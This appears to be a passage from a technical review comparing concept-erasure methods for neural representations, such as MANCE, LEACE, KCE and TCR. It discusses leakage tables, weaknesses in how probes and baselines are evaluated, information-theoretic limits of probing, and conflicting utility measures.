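- sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with answer preference as the control.

This gives 39 settings. The other 80 come from CelebA photographs, represented by vectors from the image model CLIP. Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes twice, once with the five most correlated attributes as controls and once with the five least correlated.

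As before, each method's figures come from the round with the least leakage among those that kept the loss of control accuracy within a limit. The table covers the text settings. Leakage is the number of points by which a probe beat the majority guess, averaged over the settings where the method met the limit. "At chance" means within half a point of the majority guess.

| Method | Settings within a 1-point loss | Leakage | At chance | Settings within a 5-point loss | Leakage | At chance |
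|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 38 | 18.3 | 5 | 39 | 18.6 | 5 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 30 | 9.6 | 12 | 38 | 8.9 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 39 | 4.3 | 13 | 39 | 4.0 | 13 |
| MANCE | 35 | 5.3 | 13 | 39 | 1.8 | 24 |
| MANCE+ | 38 | 1.4 | 23 | 39 | 0.7 | 29 |
| MANCE++ | 33 | 1.6 | 19 | 38 | 0.0 | 34 |

Under the one-point limit, MANCE+ leaked slightly less than MANCE++ and met the limit in more settings, although the paper presents MANCE++ as the best method. CovMatch seems to use up some of the allowed damage before the main loop begins. With a five-point limit, MANCE++ was clearly ahead. It reduced the gender probe to chance on 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so on none.

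MANCE also works when added to other methods. Under the one-point limit, it reduced INLP's average leakage from 15.2 points to 1.8. It is unclear whether it would help Obliviator. In the paper's comparison, Obliviator met the limit in only 13 settings and had already reached chance in all of them, which conflicts with the 39 settings in the main results.

On the photographs, correlated controls made erasure much harder. With a three-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance on 39 of 40 attributes when the controls were nearly unrelated and on 28 when they were closely related. For the attribute "Male", the probe fell to chance with unrelated controls, but with controls such as lipstick and heavy makeup it still beat the majority guess by 37 points, the same as after LEACE alone. Lipstick's correlation with "Male" has a magnitude of about 0.8, so no method could hide one and keep the other almost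 perfectly predictable.

### Does following the manifold cause the improvement?

To test the manifold constraint, Avitan and colleagues ran a version of MANCE++ that follows the gradient in any direction. This version left 10 points of leakage under the five-point limit, which it met in only 32 text settings.

However, the comparison changes the direction and also drops the limit on each vector's movement, using λ = 29.31, the average from MANCE++, for every vector. Using the average λ doesn't preserve the average distance moved. Suppose MANCE may move two vectors by 2 units each, and their components along $\hat{u}$ are 0.1 and 10. It sets λ to 20 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If the unconstrained version uses the same update formula with the average, 10.1, it moves them by about 1 and 101 units. So some of the damage may come from oversized steps.

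### No guarantee, and a weak test

MANCE gives no guarantee against any class of probes, and Avitan and colleagues describe their leakage figures as measurements under a fixed protocol. Starting from LEACE doesn't provide a guarantee either, because the later updates move vectors individually and the class means can separate again. Running LEACE once more at the end would restore linear guardedness on the fitting data.

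The test was also fairly easy to pass. The probe that measures leakage has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the probe that guides MANCE has 512 hidden units and trains for 800. The test includes no kernel or nearest-neighbour probes.

One result suggests that this smaller probe sometimes fails to learn. On Gemma-3-12B, it predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy after LEACE, exactly the majority rate, but with 60.6% after LEACE and CovMatch. CovMatch only deletes directions from LEACE's output, so it can't have added information about gender, and the probe trained after LEACE alone must have missed some.

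The researchers also chose the best round using the same test examples they report results on. Each text setting has 2,400 test examples, so chance alone shifts a probe's accuracy by about one point. Picking the lowest leakage from up to 60 rounds makes a near-zero figure more likely even if a little information remains. A fresh test set and a stronger probe would show how much of MANCE++'s advantage is real.

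MANCE is also slow. Erasing gender from one 1.5-billion-parameter model's vectors took about eight minutes on a fast GPU, compared with 24 seconds for Obliviator and 4 seconds for LEACE. Editing a new text requires the original training vectors as well as the probes, because every round looks up neighbours among those vectors.

### Returning the vectors to the model

Both methods produce vectors of the right size to return to the model, but both papers evaluate these vectors with separately trained classifiers instead. Their results therefore don't show how the model's later layers would respond.

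LEOPARD's strongest edits look risky. At rank 150, it rotates BERT's 768-dimensional vectors and sets 618 of the resulting coordinates to zero, which probably takes the vectors far from anything the model normally produces. Setting those coordinates to their average values instead would remove just as much information and keep the vectors closer to the originals. But INLP's failure across several layers suggests that deleting so many dimensions would still disrupt a model.

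MANCE's small steps look more suitable, and its tests used middle-layer activations, which a model could process further. But if every natural biography vector encodes a gender, an edited vector that stays on the manifold of natural vectors encodes one too, though perhaps not the original one. Erasure then works by mixing the groups until the edited vector no longer indicates the person's original label. The model might process some women's biographies as if they were men's, which differs from running it without gender information.

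## Why reported leakage differs from paper to paper

After Ravfogel and colleagues used KCE to erase gender from GloVe word vectors, a small neural network could still predict it with 97% accuracy. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report 63.5% for the same method on the same kind of vectors. This gap is larger than most differences between competing methods, so at least part of the variation in reported leakage comes from how researchers ran and measured the erasure.

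### The two figures for KCE

KCE produces two outputs that can be probed, the erased kernel features and the pre-images. A linear probe on the features scored 50.59%, while the 97% comes from pre-images. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues don't state in the main text or the appendices which output they probed, so finding out would require checking their code.

They report that KCE's output has rank 100, which fits neither the pre-images nor the features in Ravfogel and colleagues' version. The original pre-image network adds its output to the input vector, so the pre-images should have a rank close to 300. The original features come from 1,024 landmarks, and removing one direction should leave a rank far above 100. A rank of 100 could come from using only 100 landmarks, or from a pre-image network with a narrow last layer and no added input. The alignment score of 0.62 also looks low for a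 method whose pre-images kept most of their closest neighbours. The 63.5% therefore probably comes from a different configuration of KCE, whichever output the probe received.

A weaker probe is a less likely explanation. Both groups used neural-network classifiers from the same software library, and their results for linear erasure nearly agree, at 97% after KCE with a linear kernel and 95.5% after R-LACE, which uses the same game without kernels. The labels may also differ slightly. Ravfogel and colleagues ranked words along the difference between "he" and "she", whereas Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe a direction computed from several gendered pairs, but it's hard to see how that could account for 33 points.

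### Probes, baselines and stopping points

Different probes can measure anything from chance to near-perfect prediction on the same vectors. After KCE with a Gaussian kernel, probe accuracy ranged from 49% with a sigmoid kernel to 98% with a polynomial one. The sigmoid probe did worse than the linear one, even though it is nonlinear. The sigmoid probe had reached at least 99% before erasure, so a probe that works well on the original vectors can still fail on the erased ones.

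Reporting the strongest of several probes, as Akbari and colleagues do, guards against this, but it adds a small upward bias if the same test data are used to choose the probe and to report its accuracy. On 4,500 balanced test words, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. The best of ten such independent probes would score about 1.1 points above chance on average. Choosing the training round with the least measured leakage, as in the MANCE experiments, biases the reported leakage downward.

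Reported leakage depends on the baseline it is measured against. An accuracy of 64% is a leak of 14 points on balanced GloVe words, where the baseline is 50%, but less than one point on the DIAL sentiment data that Simai and colleagues used, where the majority class makes up 63.1%. Some papers report accuracy, and others report F1 minus a baseline or a rescaled accuracy, so the same probe can produce different numbers.

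Measured leakage depends on which data split is used, because an eraser can hide a concept in its own training data and leave it readable in other data. For KCE, Ravfogel and colleagues used 7,350 words for training and 3,150 for choosing the projection, so neither set gives a fair test of leakage.

Leakage also depends on when training stops. For the conditional autoencoder on BERT vectors, accuracy in predicting gender differed by almost six points between 200 and 500 training passes. Comparing methods therefore means little unless their training stops at similar leakage or utility.

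### What a failed probe leaves open

Suppose a probe assigns probability $q(c \mid z)$ to each label. Its expected log-loss is the unavoidable uncertainty $H(C \mid Z)$ plus a penalty for wrong probabilities. Subtracting the loss from $H(C)$ gives

$$H(C) - \mathrm{loss}(q) = I(Z;C) - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid Z)\,\Vert\,q(\cdot \mid Z)\bigr)\right].$$

The last term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the measured leakage on the left-hand side is only a lower bound on the information that Z holds about C.

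$\mathcal{V}$-information is the largest such gain within a class $\mathcal{V}$ of probes. Adding probes to the class never lowers it, and with all probes allowed it equals $I(Z;C)$. For the four clusters, it is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes that can also multiply the coordinates. Leakage in bits, like accuracy, therefore has to be reported with the class of probes used.

Strong claims based on a single probe are risky. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write in their slides that KRaM can "perfectly remove gender information", based on a probe accuracy of 52.6%. If their test set resembled the 4,500 words used for KCE, where the larger class made up 50.6%, this accuracy would be 2.7 standard errors above always guessing that class, so even this probe would have detected some gender information.

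### Description length: how quickly a probe learns

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two representations but need far more training examples on one of them. Description-length probing measures this difference by counting the bits needed to send the concept labels to someone who already has the vectors.

A common version divides the n examples into blocks. The sender transmits the first block's labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on both blocks, and so on. With B blocks, $n_1$ labels in the first and m classes, the total length is

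$$L = n_1\log_2 m - \sum_{i=1}^{B-1}\ \sum_{j \in \text{block } i+1}\log_2 q_i(c_j \mid z_j),$$

where $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

When 1,000 balanced binary labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 300 and 500, the first block takes 1 bit per label. If the probe needs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label for the other three blocks, the total is 260 bits. If it needs 1, 0.8 and 0.1 bits per label, the total is 490 bits. The final loss is the same in both cases, but the concept is easier to learn in the first.

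The code length still depends on the probe. No code can use fewer than $nH(C \mid Z)$ bits on average, so the saving relative to $nH(C)$ is another lower bound on the information about the concept that remains. When the code is longer than the $nH(C)$ bits needed to encode the labels alone, as in the LEOPARD experiments, its length mostly measures overfitting.

### What an independence test adds

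An independence test, such as the HSIC permutation test that Simai and colleagues ran, checks for any dependence between Z and C without requiring a classifier to exploit it. If the examples are drawn independently and were not used to fit the eraser, such a test at the 5% level falsely rejects independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. A rejection is therefore good evidence of dependence, including dependence that the available probes missed.

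Failing to reject independence is much weaker evidence than rejecting it. Suppose no vector occurs twice, and a coin toss fixes the concept label of each possible vector. Z then completely determines C, but in any finite sample the labels look like independent coin tosses. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would on average detect at most 5% of these arrangements. No finite sample can therefore rule out every possible leak, though real representations probably don't encode gender so arbitrarily.

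Tests are also a poor measure of a leak's size, because a larger sample can expose even a weak dependence, as it did for the autoencoder's vectors. Probes complement tests because a probe's accuracy shows how much someone could exploit. But probes need large samples too, since a one-point advantage over a 50% baseline equals two standard errors only with 10,000 test examples.

### When a task classifier gives the concept away

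A probe tries to predict C directly, but the predictions of an ordinary task classifier can also reveal C. In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues study when this can happen if the classifier uses linearly guarded vectors.

With two task labels, a linear classifier divides the space along a single boundary. Guessing one gender on each side of that boundary is itself a linear probe, so guessing gender from the classifier's predictions can't be more accurate than the best linear probe. If the genders are equally common and no linear probe exceeds 50% accuracy by more than ε, the demographic parity gap, summed over both labels, is at most 4ε. This holds however unevenly the genders are distributed within each task class.

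The condition concerns accuracy, and LEACE's guarantee doesn't supply it. Let Y and C each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let them agree 90% of the time, and let the representation be the single number Z = 5Y − 4C:

| Y | C | Share of items | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | 9 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | −9 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −1 |

Z averages zero for both values of C, so it is linearly guarded in LEACE's sense, and a linear probe trained to minimise log-loss learns nothing about C. But the sign of Z equals Y, which matches C 90% of the time. The log-loss version of the theorem avoids such cases by considering only probes that output one of two fixed probabilities, δ or 1 − δ. These probes incur no more loss for a mistake at the outlying values 9 and −9 than for any other mistake, and this Z isn't guarded against them.

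With more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. For the four clusters, a four-class linear classifier with weight vectors 3 times (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) assigns the correct quadrant a probability of 99.5%, and the quadrant determines C. Reading C from the four labels combines several boundaries, which a single linear probe can't do. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same construction works whenever a set of linear boundaries divides the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

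One experiment tested gender leakage from classifiers that used BERT vectors of biographies after R-LACE, with 15 random pairs of professions for the two-label case. Ordinary profession classifiers leaked far less gender information than the original vectors contained. Two-label classifiers trained specifically to reveal gender leaked somewhat more, because R-LACE's protection didn't carry over perfectly to held-out data. With four to eight labels, classifiers trained to reveal gender leaked almost all the gender information.

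Those labels were invented during training and were not occupations, so the result describes a worst case. A multiclass classifier followed by a gender classifier is effectively a neural network with one hidden unit per label. Four to eight hidden units were enough to recover gender after erasure, so a probe doesn't need to be especially powerful to test the erasure.

### Leakage within a task class

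In the example Z = 5Y − 4C, C also leaks within each task class. Among the items with Y = +1, Z is either 1 or 9, which reveals C without error. A linear probe trained on a single task class therefore predicts C perfectly, even though one trained on all the items cannot detect it.

This affects how to read recent results by Pont and Garth. Their method, Topological Concept Representations (TCR), scores how well linear probes recover each concept and how much erasing one concept harms another. It then transforms the vectors to reduce that interference, and an existing eraser can be applied afterward. The main comparison includes only results with linear leakage below 10%. If the leakage scale runs from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect prediction, as its name suggests, the 10% cutoff corresponds to 55% balanced accuracy for a two-valued concept.

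On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which species correlates with background, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 13.7% with LEACE alone and 74.5% when TCR was applied first. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that a linearly guarded representation that separates correlated task classes on average must leak the concept within at least one of them. The improvement therefore occurs in a setting where a linear criterion applied to the whole dataset can miss a leak. Such a criterion also doesn't measure how well KRaM and Obliviator hide the background from nonlinear probes.

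Pont and Garth acknowledge the limits of the linear criterion and add two stronger diagnostics: linear probes that know the true task class, and nonlinear probes such as a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each can detect leakage that the other misses. If the four clusters are equally common in every task class, linear probes within the classes still fail, but an MLP can succeed. If Z is independent of C overall but not among the nurses, an MLP that sees only Z fails, but a probe trained on nurses alone can succeed.

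Comparisons between methods also depend on the leakage threshold. On Waterbirds, INLP reached a worst-group accuracy of 27.9% at 6.9% leakage, while erasure with TCR reached 71.2% at 4.3%. Several older methods recovered much of their accuracy once the researchers relaxed the threshold, so a table at one strict threshold shows TCR's advantage near its largest.

### Utility figures disagree too

Measures of what survives can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report both rank and neighbour overlap for the GloVe words:

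| Method | Rank | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 300 | 0.50 |
| R-LACE | 300 | 0.93 |
| FaRM | 247 | 0.65 |
| KRaM | 246 | 0.65 |
| INLP | 210 | 0.85 |
| KRaM, linear map | 130 | 0.73 |

Random vectors tie for the highest rank because rank counts every direction in which the vectors vary at all, including those that contain only noise.

Neighbour overlap and prediction accuracy can also give different results. CLUB, one of the mutual-information methods, brought alignment close to chance but left gender almost fully predictable. If gender had been the task to preserve, the result would have looked almost perfect by accuracy. ICVAE's alignment on GloVe was 0.50, the same as for random vectors, yet on DIAL it kept sentiment accuracy well above chance. The ICVAE comparison is only suggestive because the datasets differ.

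The measures can give very different results for the same edit. If one of 300 coordinates is multiplied by 1,000, that coordinate almost entirely determines which vectors are neighbours, and alignment can fall sharply. Yet rank doesn't change, a decoder can rebuild X exactly, and a suitably trained task classifier loses no accuracy. Deleting a coordinate that holds 1% of the variance keeps reconstruction error small and preserves most neighbours, but accuracy drops to chance if the task depended on that coordinate.
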